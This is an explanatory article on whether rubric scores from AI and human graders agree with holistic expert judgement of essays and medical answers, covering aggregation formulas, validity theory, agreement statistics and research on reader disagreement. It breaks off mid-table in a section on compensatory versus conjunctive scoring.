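# Validating AI grading of essays and other complex work against holistic human judgement

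## What are component scores and holistic judgements?

AI grading is the use of software to mark work that has no single correct answer, such as school essays, replies to medical questions, legal drafts and research plans. Programs have marked essays since the 1960s. Today the grader is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and developers also use its marks to compare AI models and train new ones. In most of these systems, the grader checks the work against a list of criteria, and a formula adds up the points. A teacher or a doctor can also read the whole piece and give one verdict on it. Whether the two methods agree has to be tested.

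*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which component scores and holistic judgement disagree. A language model used the same criteria to score two matched answers, one with a safe instruction and one with a dose a hundred times too high, and gave them indistinguishable scores. A holistic judgement would almost certainly favour the safe answer, since no pharmacist would rate the two as equal. Farrow and colleagues also planted errors of 13 kinds, one at a time, in otherwise unchanged answers, and asked 12 clinical reviewers to look at 117 of the resulting pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, the reviewers judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Two reviewers read each pair and agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, so the human judgements are not perfectly reliable either.

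### Ways of grading

In holistic scoring, a reader gives a piece of work one mark for its overall quality. Examination boards that use it train their readers on anchor papers, which are sample scripts that illustrate the marks on the scale, and usually have two or more readers mark each script independently. A reader may well think about organisation or spelling, but nobody calculates the mark from separate marks for those things. The drawback is that a student who gets 3 out of 6 can't tell from the mark what to fix.

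In analytic scoring, the reader works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry different weights, and gives a component score for each criterion. An aggregation rule then combines the component scores into a total. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, separates analytic rubrics in the narrow sense from atomic ones. Analytic rubrics in this sense have a graded mark on each dimension, such as 0 to 10 for organisation, while every criterion in an atomic rubric is a yes-or-no proposition. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives typical yes-or-no criteria for medical answers, such as whether the answer lists at least three symptoms of a condition or advises the user to consult a healthcare provider. Chen and colleagues also want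 criteria to be independent of one another. Human markers find that hard, because a reader who likes one quality of an essay tends to mark up the others too (psychologists call this the halo effect).

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two whole pieces of work and picks the better one instead of marking each. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, gives each piece a quality value q and sets the probability that A beats B at e^q(A) ÷ (e^q(A) + e^q(B)). If judges prefer A to B three times in four, A sits about 1.1 units above B. With enough choices, the model can place two essays on one scale even if no judge ever compared them directly. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that builds rubrics from doctors' preferences, collected choices of this kind by having three physicians compare whole answers to 7,034 medical queries. The physicians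 were unanimous on 55.2% of the queries, and the researchers took the majority vote on the rest.

A model grader is a language model that grades in place of a person, whether by giving one overall mark, choosing between two answers or going down a rubric line by line. People use one mostly because of the volume of grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the medical information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Its criteria come from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The grading took 41,180 separate checks, and the project's human coders had no clinical training, so GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did it. Using a model grader is a separate decision from scoring by parts, since either a person or a model can follow a rubric or judge the whole.

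### From criteria to a total

The most common rule of aggregation is a weighted sum. In the notation of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each criterion i has a weight w(i), and s(i) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Then:

score = (sum of w(i) × s(i) over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria that describe a fault carry negative weights, and a score below zero counts as zero. Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, experts chose whole numbers from −10 to 10. They gave 8 to 10 to criteria that a correct answer must meet, 4 to 7 to criteria that meaningfully strengthen an answer, and 1 to 3 to optional extras.

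Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. Here is an invented rubric for that question, on the same scale, with two answers scored against it.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct dose for the child's weight | +9 | no | yes |
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | +6 | yes | yes |
| States how long to wait between doses | +5 | yes | no |
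| Recommends fluids | +3 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | no |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | no | no |

The positive weights add up to 25. Answer A earns 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 16 points, a score of 0.64. Answer B earns 9 + 6 = 15 points, a score of 0.60. If A had also recommended aspirin, which doctors avoid in small children, its score would have dropped to 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. A scores higher than B without a correct dose because the easier criteria make up for it. This is called compensation. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes each criterion contributes independently and linearly, so fluids are worth 3 points whether or not the dose is right.

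Small changes to the formula make a large difference to the score. Mahmoud and colleagues use a version that gives credit for each fault an answer avoids and adds the absolute values of the negative weights to the denominator. Answer A then scores (16 + 8) ÷ 33, or 0.73, and still ranks above B, which scores 0.70. On real data, they report that one small language model scored 0.212 on HealthBench with the usual formula and 0.474 with theirs. A rubric percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

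Component scores can also be compared without adding them up. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) uses Pareto dominance, under which one piece of work beats another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. A strength on one criterion can't make up for a weakness on another, and a disagreement about a single criterion can undo the whole comparison.

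### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings give the same result. Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning and use people give to a score. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that marked essays by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, but that would not show that the count measures good writing. Validity does depend on reliability, because a mark that changes every time someone regrades the same essay cannot support much of an interpretation.

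Most later work on validity starts from the account of Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. He holds that two major threats to validity operate in every assessment. He defines both in terms of the construct, the quality that an assessment is meant to measure.

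The first is construct underrepresentation, which means the assessment leaves out part of the construct. The hundredfold overdose is an example, if safe dosing is part of the quality of a medical answer and no criterion covers the dose. Farrow and colleagues produced the same defect on purpose. They scored pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions using rubrics full of specific facts. When they deleted the fact-checking criteria, the share of pairs in which both answers got equal scores rose from 3.6% to 39% among the pairs with the most subtle errors.

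Rubrics are likely to favor qualities that readers agree on. The instructions for *PRBench* required criteria on which most readers would agree, which is sensible if the aim is reliable scoring, but some valued qualities get little agreement. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three undergraduates in Korean language and literature score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' averaged scores reached .821 for the total, .405 for creativity of content and .231 for natural Korean phrasing. The student essays did best against the machine-written ones on these low-agreement qualities, which a rubric limited to criteria with good agreement would have left out.

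Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which factors outside the construct affect the score. His example is a test of subject knowledge with reading passages so difficult that poor readers lose marks for their reading. With model graders, an answer's score can depend partly on which model grades it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports training runs in which two models, GPT-4o-mini and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rated the same answers by the same rubrics. The researchers masked about a quarter of 25,600 answers from training, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those.

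Messick acknowledges that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of some broader mathematical ability. The same difficulty arises with the Korean essays. Machine-written essays beat student essays by 18.35 points on average, and two criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that lead. Spelling is surely part of writing well, but how much it should count is a decision about the construct. Park and Han's rubric gave half of all points to expression, while the official Korean framework it was based on gives 10 out of 45. The study had only six student essays, and its readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier, separate batch were machine-written. It is therefore weak evidence about who writes better, but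 better evidence of how much the choice of weights can affect the result.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tries to measure Messick's threats. Five expert personas each propose objectives for a good answer to the task, then rate every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. A criterion that matches no objective, or only a marginal one, gets a low relevance score. The method also mixes in impostor criteria, such as generic statements about quality, to check that the ratings distinguish them from real ones. The method should catch padding in a rubric, but it is less clear that it can catch an omission that all five personas share.

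Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that one validates a proposed interpretation and use of scores, not the test itself. In his account, anyone who relies on a score should set out the chain of inferences from the graded work to the conclusion and check each link. More ambitious claims need more support. For example, the same rubric total could be used to support three claims about a new version of a model. The claim that it meets more of the rubric's criteria than the old version is modest. The claim that it gives better medical advice needs evidence that the criteria cover what makes advice good, and the claim that it is safe for patients needs much more evidence than that. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using one word for both meaning and use. He considers them incompatible concerns that call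 for different methods, so evidence of what a score means does not by itself justify what someone plans to do with it.

### Measuring agreement

Much of the evidence about graders consists of agreement statistics, which can differ widely for the same marks. Exact agreement is the share of pieces to which two graders give the same mark. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two graders' marks follow a straight line, even if one grader consistently gives higher marks. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of pieces in which both graders prefer the same piece. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 minus a ratio, which is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks divided by the average expected if the same marks were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one.

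Here a teacher and two imaginary programs mark five essays from 1 to 6.

| | Teacher | Strict program | Erratic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay P | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Essay Q | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Essay R | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Essay S | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Essay T | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Exact agreement with teacher | – | 0% | 80% |
| Correlation with teacher | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise agreement with teacher | – | 100% | 60% |
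| Quadratic weighted kappa | – | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The strict program's marks correlate perfectly with the teacher's but never match them. If the pass mark is 4, it fails essay R, which the teacher passed. Kappa is still 0.80 because the program is always off by just one mark, so the average squared difference is 1, compared with 5 for random pairing. Adding one mark to every essay would correct this. The erratic program matches the teacher on four essays out of five but gives the best essay the lowest mark on the scale. Anyone who saw only its exact agreement would think it was the better grader. Which statistic to trust depends on whether the marks will be used to rank essays, as a prize committee does, or to decide which ones pass, as a certifying body does.

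### Two questions about one total

A rubric total can be wrong for two reasons, and testing for one does not test for the other. First, the grader may misapply a criterion. *Judging the Judges* describes a question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow. The rubric's essential items included a clear statement that the child's refusal should stand. The answer concluded that overriding the child could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99, a high mark. Second, the grader may apply every criterion correctly and the total may still not reflect the answer's quality, for example when no criterion covers the dose.

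For the first kind of error, researchers compare the grader's verdicts on single criteria with those of experts, usually using macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't score well by marking every criterion as met. In a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* found a macro-F1 of .707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with .681 between physicians. That is a respectable result, though it partly reflects how often physicians disagree. It supports the claim that GPT-4.1 can apply a HealthBench criterion about as well as a doctor can, but it doesn't measure whether adding up the criteria identifies the better answer.

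For that, someone has to judge whole answers without reference to the rubric. *ExecRubrics* describes the usual test, which takes pairs of answers where one is known to be preferred and counts how often the rubric gives that answer the higher score. The preferences have to be independent of the rubric, as the physicians' votes in *ClinAlign* were before anyone turned them into criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues ran both kinds of check with a panel of three recent models. On single criteria, each model agreed well with medical and science experts, with macro-F1 around 80 out of 100. But when the same three models compared pairs of medical answers, they mostly preferred one answer with the rubric and the other without it.

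## How far do experts agree about a whole piece of work?

A holistic judgement can serve as a standard for other grades only if another expert reading the same work would largely agree with it. Diederich, French and Carlton tested this in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), with 53 readers and 300 papers by American college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, who chose from nine grades. The researchers imposed no common standard because they wanted to see how much opinions differ without one.

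The readers disagreed a great deal. Of the 300 papers, 94% received seven, eight or all nine of the possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. This count overstates the disagreement, since one eccentric reader among 53 is enough to add a grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between two readers doesn't have that problem, but it was still only .31, which means that one reader's grades accounted for about a tenth of the variance in another's.

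To find out what divided the readers, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups whose grades rose and fell together. They found five "schools of thought" and judged from the readers' comments on the papers what each school cared about: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. However, more than half of the variability in the grades was either random or peculiar to a single reader.

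Readers also shared a core of agreement on general merit. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, point to an appendix of the 1961 report, where the correlations among the factors reduce to one general factor. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had already found a large general factor and three weak groups of readers in a study with 20 readers and 38 essays, but they conceded that the groups might be due to chance. The shared core is therefore better established than the exact list of schools.

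### Adding readers

If readers share a core of judgement and differ in ways peculiar to each, averaging should bring out the core. Suppose that every mark is the sum of two things: the essay's quality as readers in general see it, and a deviation that belongs to one reader on one day. Call the variance of quality V and the variance of the deviations E. Two readers' marks then correlate at r = V ÷ (V + E), because only quality is common to both. When k readers average their marks, quality stays as it was, but independent deviations partly cancel and their variance falls to E ÷ k. The reliability of the average is V ÷ (V + E ÷ k), which in terms of r is:

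R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table shows its results for readers who agree as little as Diederich's did and for a hypothetical team of trained readers whose scores correlate at .70.

| Readers averaged | Reliability if two readers correlate at .31 | Reliability if two readers correlate at .70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .31 | .70 |
| 2 | .47 | .82 |
| 4 | .64 | .90 |
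| 10 | .82 | .96 |
| 20 | .90 | .98 |
| 53 | .96 | .99 |

So the average grade of Diederich's 53 readers would have been very reliable, although almost any two of them disagreed. Training readers until their grades correlate at .70 reduces the number of readers needed for a reliability of .90 from 20 to 4.

British examiners were pooling marks well before 1961. According to Haswell and Elliot, the county of Devon began in 1940 having four teachers mark each school entrance essay quickly and independently, then averaging their marks. American testers were more pessimistic, and in 1952 an Educational Testing Service report, *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, described a "stone wall" blocking progress towards reliable and valid essay tests.

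*The Measurement of Writing Ability* (Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman, 1966) did much to change American opinion. According to Haswell and Elliot, each student wrote five essays, and five readers gave each essay a quick holistic mark on a three-point scale. This scale is very coarse, but adding up a student's 25 marks gives a total between 25 and 75. Godshalk and colleagues estimated that the reliability of this total would be .92 with new readers marking the same essays, and .84 with both new readers and new topics.

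The gap between those two figures comes from the writers, who do better on some topics and days than on others. Diederich saw this at the University of Chicago in 1943, when a quarter of his students got a different score on a second essay three weeks after the first. Fixing this requires more essays from each writer rather than more readers. In a 1951 study of Edinburgh schoolchildren, which Haswell and Elliot also summarise, Finlayson put the overall reliability of one essay marked by three examiners at .79 and expected .88 from two essays, which matches the result of the same formula with k = 2. Likewise, judging an AI model takes many answers, even if several readers can settle how good one of them is.

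Pooled reading also proved practical on a large scale. The College Board's English Composition Test of December 1963 included a 20-minute essay. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964) report in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* that 145 people read the papers of about 80,000 candidates in a week.

### Choosing between two pieces

Another weakness of marks is that one reader's 4 may be another reader's 5. Comparative judgement avoids this because every judge, generous or severe, has to pick the better of two pieces.

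The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his account, the impression a piece of work makes varies each time someone looks at it, and these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around a central value. A judge comparing two pieces picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. The better piece nearly always wins if the central values are far apart relative to the scatter, but it often loses if they are close. Thurstone's law uses this relationship to convert the share of judges who prefer one piece to the other into a distance between the two on a scale.

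The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with a slightly different one that makes the arithmetic easier. The distance between two pieces is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Suppose 15 of 20 judges prefer essay A to essay B, odds of 3 to 1, and 16 of 24 prefer B to essay C, odds of 2 to 1. If C is at zero, B is at ln 2 = 0.69 and A is at ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79.

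Nobody has yet compared A with C, but the model predicts odds of e^1.79, or 6 to 1, so about 86% of judges should prefer A. (Thurstone's normal curve gives 87%.) If 14 judges compare them, about 12 should choose A. If only 7 do, no set of three values can reproduce all the results, so the software finds the values that make the recorded choices as a whole most probable. If the misfit persists over many comparisons, it suggests that the judges are not ranking the essays by a single quality.

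Researchers usually report the reliability of such a scale as the share of the variance in the estimated values that is not estimation error. If the values have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is (4 − 0.4) ÷ 4 = .90. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, found that assessments reached a reliability of .70 with 10 to 14 comparisons per piece and .90 with 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach .70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach .90. The amount of reading this requires explains some of the interest in using language models as judges.

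In *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Pollitt (2012) proposed using software to pair essays that seem close in quality, based on the results so far, because judges learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a dreadful one. He reported a reliability of .96 for a large set of children's writing.

Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, objected that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient. Early estimates depend heavily on chance, and an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners. It seldom meets the lower-placed essays that might have beaten it. Even if it loses half of its later comparisons, it keeps a high value because its opponents have high values too. The estimates therefore spread out further than the real differences in quality, and this extra spread raises the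 calculated reliability. Adaptive pairing produced sizeable coefficients even when Bramley simulated judges who chose at random.

This objection applies to how the essays are paired, not to comparative judgement itself. To get a trustworthy figure, researchers can pair the essays at random. A stricter check is to split the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices, and correlate the two scales.

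### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among readers limits how well any grader can appear to do. Random deviations make marks vary more without making them vary together, so they pull correlations towards zero. If the deviations in the two sets of marks are independent, the effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grader × reliability of the human standard)

A program that always reproduced exactly what readers in general think of an essay would have a true correlation and a reliability of 1. Yet its correlation would be only √.31 = .56 with a single reader from Diederich's study and √.82 = .90 with the average of ten such readers. These agreement ceilings depend on how many people supplied the human standard.

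The ceiling of .56 is well above .31, the correlation between two of the readers. A program can agree with a human reader better than a second human does because it adds no random deviations. A grader can therefore agree with experts as well as they agree with each other, as is often claimed, and still be far below the ceiling. The same applies to choices between two pieces. If three judges in four prefer A, two judges picked at random agree 62.5% of the time, while a grader that always picks A agrees with a random judge 75% of the time.

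An observed correlation means little unless we know how reliable the human standard was. Dividing the correlation by the square root of that reliability corrects for the standard's unreliability. Suppose that a perfectly consistent program correlates at .50 with a human standard. If the standard is one of Diederich's readers, the corrected figure is .50 ÷ .56, or about .90, which would be excellent. If the standard is an average of ten readers, the corrected figure is .55, and the program is missing much of what readers see.

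The correction can mislead, though. An observed correlation of .60 with a standard whose estimated reliability is .31 would be corrected to 1.08, which is impossible. A less extreme error of the same kind would go unnoticed. Published figures should show both the raw and the corrected correlation.

Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, went further and argued that the correction can be used to estimate validity when the test questions are a representative sample of the performance that matters. That condition is the main difficulty, because twenty-minute essays on set topics may be a fair sample of how people write in exams but a poor sample of how they write in general.

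### Physicians with explicit criteria

Experts still disagree when they judge work against written criteria. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians wrote the criteria and also judged whether answers met them, one criterion at a time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

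The physicians only had to decide whether an answer met a specific criterion, not judge it holistically. Even so, disagreement on 22.5% of cases is more substantial than it looks. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is roughly .36, not far from the .31 between Diederich's untrained readers of whole essays.

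The two figures come from very different tasks, and the comparison is a little unfair to criteria. A yes or no carries less information than one of nine grades, and a total over many criteria is more reliable than any single verdict, just as an average of many readers is more reliable than one reader. When three physicians judged whole answers in *ClinAlign*, they were unanimous on 55.2% of queries. If each choice was between two answers, two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average, or .40 after correction for chance. On these numbers, explicit criteria have no obvious advantage in agreement.

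Borgohain and Mariathas found little that explained the disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being checked accounted for 15.8% of the variance in whether answers passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria written in evaluative language than about those in factual or procedural language, but the wording and length measures together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

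Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance in the verdicts to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency. The figure probably overstates both, because their model has no term for the quality of the individual answer. The remainder therefore also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. With two physicians to a case, a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that about three fifths of the variance is disagreement within cases.

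The one factor that stood out was the kind of uncertainty in a conversation, which other physicians had earlier labelled for some of the conversations. The graders split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% where there was none. So physicians seem able to agree on how well an answer handles a medical unknown, but they disagree more when they have to guess at the patient's situation. A benchmark's designers can reduce that disagreement by supplying the missing details, but most disagreement would remain, since the labels explained only 3.4% of its variation.

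Two physicians per case are also too few to determine the highest agreement with physicians that a model grader could reach. Suppose that on every case 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other. Two physicians would then disagree about 22.5% of the time, and a grader that always gave the more common verdict would match a physician 87% of the time. Now suppose instead that physicians all agree on 55% of cases and are evenly divided on the other 45%. Two physicians would again disagree 22.5% of the time, but no grader could match a physician more than 77.5% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the limited agreement between GPT-4.1 and the physicians to physician disagreement rather than to the model. That could be right, but confirming it would require several more physicians per case.

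### Biases that readers share

Averaging scores cancels only the deviations that differ from reader to reader. A bias that all readers share remains in the average no matter how many readers there are, and it makes their agreement look better.

Handwriting is the best-documented example. In the usual experiment, readers mark neat and untidy copies of the same text. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reviewed such work and found that the neat copies get higher marks. Length is another example. When the College Board published sample essays for its new SAT writing test in 2005, Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that he could predict most of their scores from length alone (*SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, *The New York Times*, 2005).

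It is harder to show that length is a bias than that handwriting is. Copying an essay out more neatly doesn't change its ideas, but a student with more to say will usually write more in the time allowed. A correlation between length and marks therefore doesn't prove that readers reward padding. A better test is to add empty sentences to an essay and see whether its mark goes up. Handwriting is sometimes relevant too, because a school that means to teach it can reasonably want marks to reflect it. Haswell and Elliot note that handwriting was one of six criteria in a British study, from around 1934, of entrance essays by children of about eleven, and that Diederich's later marking scale for teachers also included it.

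Critics have also said that holistic raters read too fast and too superficially, and let a first impression decide the mark (Gardiner, 2004, *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*). The speed was often deliberate. Ann Coward, who ran an early comparison of marking methods at the Educational Testing Service in 1950, told her readers to judge "boldly, decisively, and rapidly". If a strong opening paragraph impresses every hurried reader in the same way, they will agree closely but all overlook a weak ending. Experts whose judgements will serve as a standard for long answers need enough time to read to the end and check the facts.

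### Error or a difference in values?

The Spearman–Brown formula treats whatever readers don't share as error. Some of it clearly is, because individual readers are inconsistent. In Finlayson's study, the marks that a single teacher gave to the same essays on two occasions correlated at only about .69. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice, and their two diagnoses agreed in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding. The physicians in HealthBench never graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how consistent they were.

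But a reader who gives a dull, correct essay a low mark on Monday and again on Friday is showing a stable preference rather than making a random error. If Finlayson's .69 applied to Diederich's readers, about 31% of the variance in a reader's grades would be shared with other readers, another 31% would be inconsistency, and the remaining 38% would be that reader's own stable taste. These shares are only an illustration, because the two studies had very different readers and essays, but they show how a second reading by the same people could separate inconsistency from stable taste.

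Averaging scores can hide consistent differences in what experts value. For example, five of ten readers might care mostly about ideas and the other five about correctness. The first group gives an inventive but careless essay a 6 and a correct but empty one a 2, and the second group does the reverse. Everyone gives a middling essay a 4. All three essays average 4, and adding a hundred readers split the same way would only make that average more precise. Changing the mix of readers would change the ranking, so choosing experts partly means choosing what counts as good work.

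The traditional remedy for disagreement is training. Diederich recommended in 1946 that readers mark the same four or five papers, compare results and agree on what to look for. He reckoned that once they shared standards fairly well, only one paper in ten or twelve would need a joint rereading. Training certainly raises agreement, but some of the gain may come from readers setting aside opinions they still hold. Several writing scholars have made a similar complaint about the 1961 study, saying it reduced a rich variety of responses to five factors. Haswell was one of those critics but came to think the complaint unfair (*Paul B. Diederich?*, 2014). Diederich meant his later scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for working out their differences, and he was not fond of single marks.

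When two pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is dangerous, at least one of them is normally wrong and they can look it up, but there may be nothing to look up when two editors disagree about an essay's unusual style. Researchers who use human judgements as a standard can have experts judge independently, then discuss their disagreements, and record which ones disappear once somebody points out a missed fact. The remaining disagreements should stay in the data as split votes. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly suggest scoring model graders separately on agreed and contested cases, so that missing an error that every physician saw does not count the same as siding with a minority of them.

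## Do scores for the parts add up to the judgement of the whole?

Teachers who mark with a rubric sometimes find that an essay they think mediocre earns a high total, or that one they think brilliant does not. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that careless marking explains only part of this. After discussing grading with academics in many fields, he concluded that holistic and rubric marking would give many pieces of work different grades even if nobody made a mistake, because no list of criteria written in advance can settle what makes a complex piece of work good.

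Sadler says that any such list of criteria is only a sample. Published rubrics for essays usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection he describes had more than 50 and could have been longer. An essay may be good for a reason that isn't among the dozen criteria its marker is using, and the marker may realise this only while reading. Sadler calls these criteria emergent. A teacher who counts an emergent criterion breaks the promise to students that only the listed criteria matter, but ignoring it means giving a grade the teacher believes is wrong. A longer list would help only up to a point, because readers can recognise some qualities that they can't put into words.

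Criteria also overlap. A marker who has scored "coherence" often has little left to assess under "structure", so adding the two scores counts the same quality twice. Criteria can interact as well. Vivid examples might strengthen an essay with a clear argument but make a muddled one harder to follow. With six criteria, 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations could interact in this way, and a weighted sum accounts for none of them.

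Sadler suggests a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on all the criteria, or a piece that is strong on all of them but still not good. Farrow and colleagues in effect tried the second half of this test when they planted dangerous errors in medical answers and scored the answers again.

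His evidence is mostly those conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how often the mismatches occur or how large they are. He also accepts that holistic marking has serious faults. Markers drift towards leniency or severity, they mark an average essay harshly after several excellent ones, and some are biased by race or gender. He exempts work whose criteria fully define its quality, such as a solution judged only on correctness, efficiency and robustness.

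An incomplete list of qualities can still produce nearly the right ranking if work that is strong in the listed qualities tends to be strong in the missing ones too. Psychologists who study prediction have found that very crude sums can predict surprisingly well.

### When simple sums beat experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were weighted sums, with weights chosen to fit past cases, and they were generally more accurate. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that even sums with badly chosen weights tend to predict better than expert intuition.

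One of Dawes's examples comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where academics rated 111 graduate students from 1 to 5 some years after admission. A formula fitted to the students' entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges correlated with these ratings at .38. Giving the three measures equal weight raised the correlation to .48. The average rating of the admissions committee, whose members had read the applications, correlated at .19. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.24 to .56, and the example would be weak on its own. However, Dawes reports that he could find no study in which experts beat a formula that used the same codable information.

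A study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes also describes, is closer to essay marking because the experts themselves supplied the component scores. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' codes did predict survival. Dawes explains this by saying that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find.

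A formula fitted to a person's judgements can even be more accurate than that person. Researchers asked psychology students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' grades from ten measures, then fitted a weighted sum to each judge's predictions. Every sum predicted the actual grades better than the judge it came from. The usual explanation is that the sum captures the judge's general policy without the day-to-day inconsistency. A rubric total could beat a single reader's overall impression of an essay for the same reason, since inconsistency accounts for a good deal of the disagreement between readers.

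Dawes's comparison, however, holds when the expert and the formula have the same codable information. But Sadler thinks the reader of an essay has more, because much of what the reader notices never becomes a score. Dawes also requires that a higher value on each measure predicts a better outcome, whatever the other values are. This is plausible for grades and test scores but can fail for written advice. For example, a confident, readable style improves a correct answer about a child's medicine but may make a wrong one more dangerous.

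The larger difficulty is that these studies had an outcome to predict, and essays seldom have one. Without the survival times, Einhorn could have shown that the doctors' overall ratings and the formula disagreed, but not which was wrong. Later grades depend on much besides one essay, and an essay's effect on its readers is just another set of opinions. Dawes was willing to use a simple sum even where nobody can measure the outcome. That may be sensible policy, but his evidence that sums beat experts comes from cases with measurable outcomes.

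The Oregon study suggests a partial substitute, because its outcome was also a set of human opinions. On average, about five academics had rated each student, and they had known the students for years, unlike the admissions committee. For essays, researchers could test whether one reader's rubric total predicts the average holistic mark of an independent panel better than that reader's own holistic mark does. This would show which method comes closer to what the panel values, which is what most people who validate a grader want to know. It couldn't show that the panel values the right things because, as Sadler points out, holistic judgements, even averaged ones, can only be checked against more judgements.

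### Compensation and criteria that must hold

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Under a conjunctive rule, work must instead reach a minimum on every criterion, or on certain named ones, to earn a grade. Suppose a history exam asks why the Roman Republic fell. One student writes a polished narrative of the period that barely addresses the question, and another answers it in plain, rather clumsy prose. The marker scores each criterion from 0 to 10.

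| Criterion | Weight | Polished essay | Plain essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 3 | 2 | 7 |
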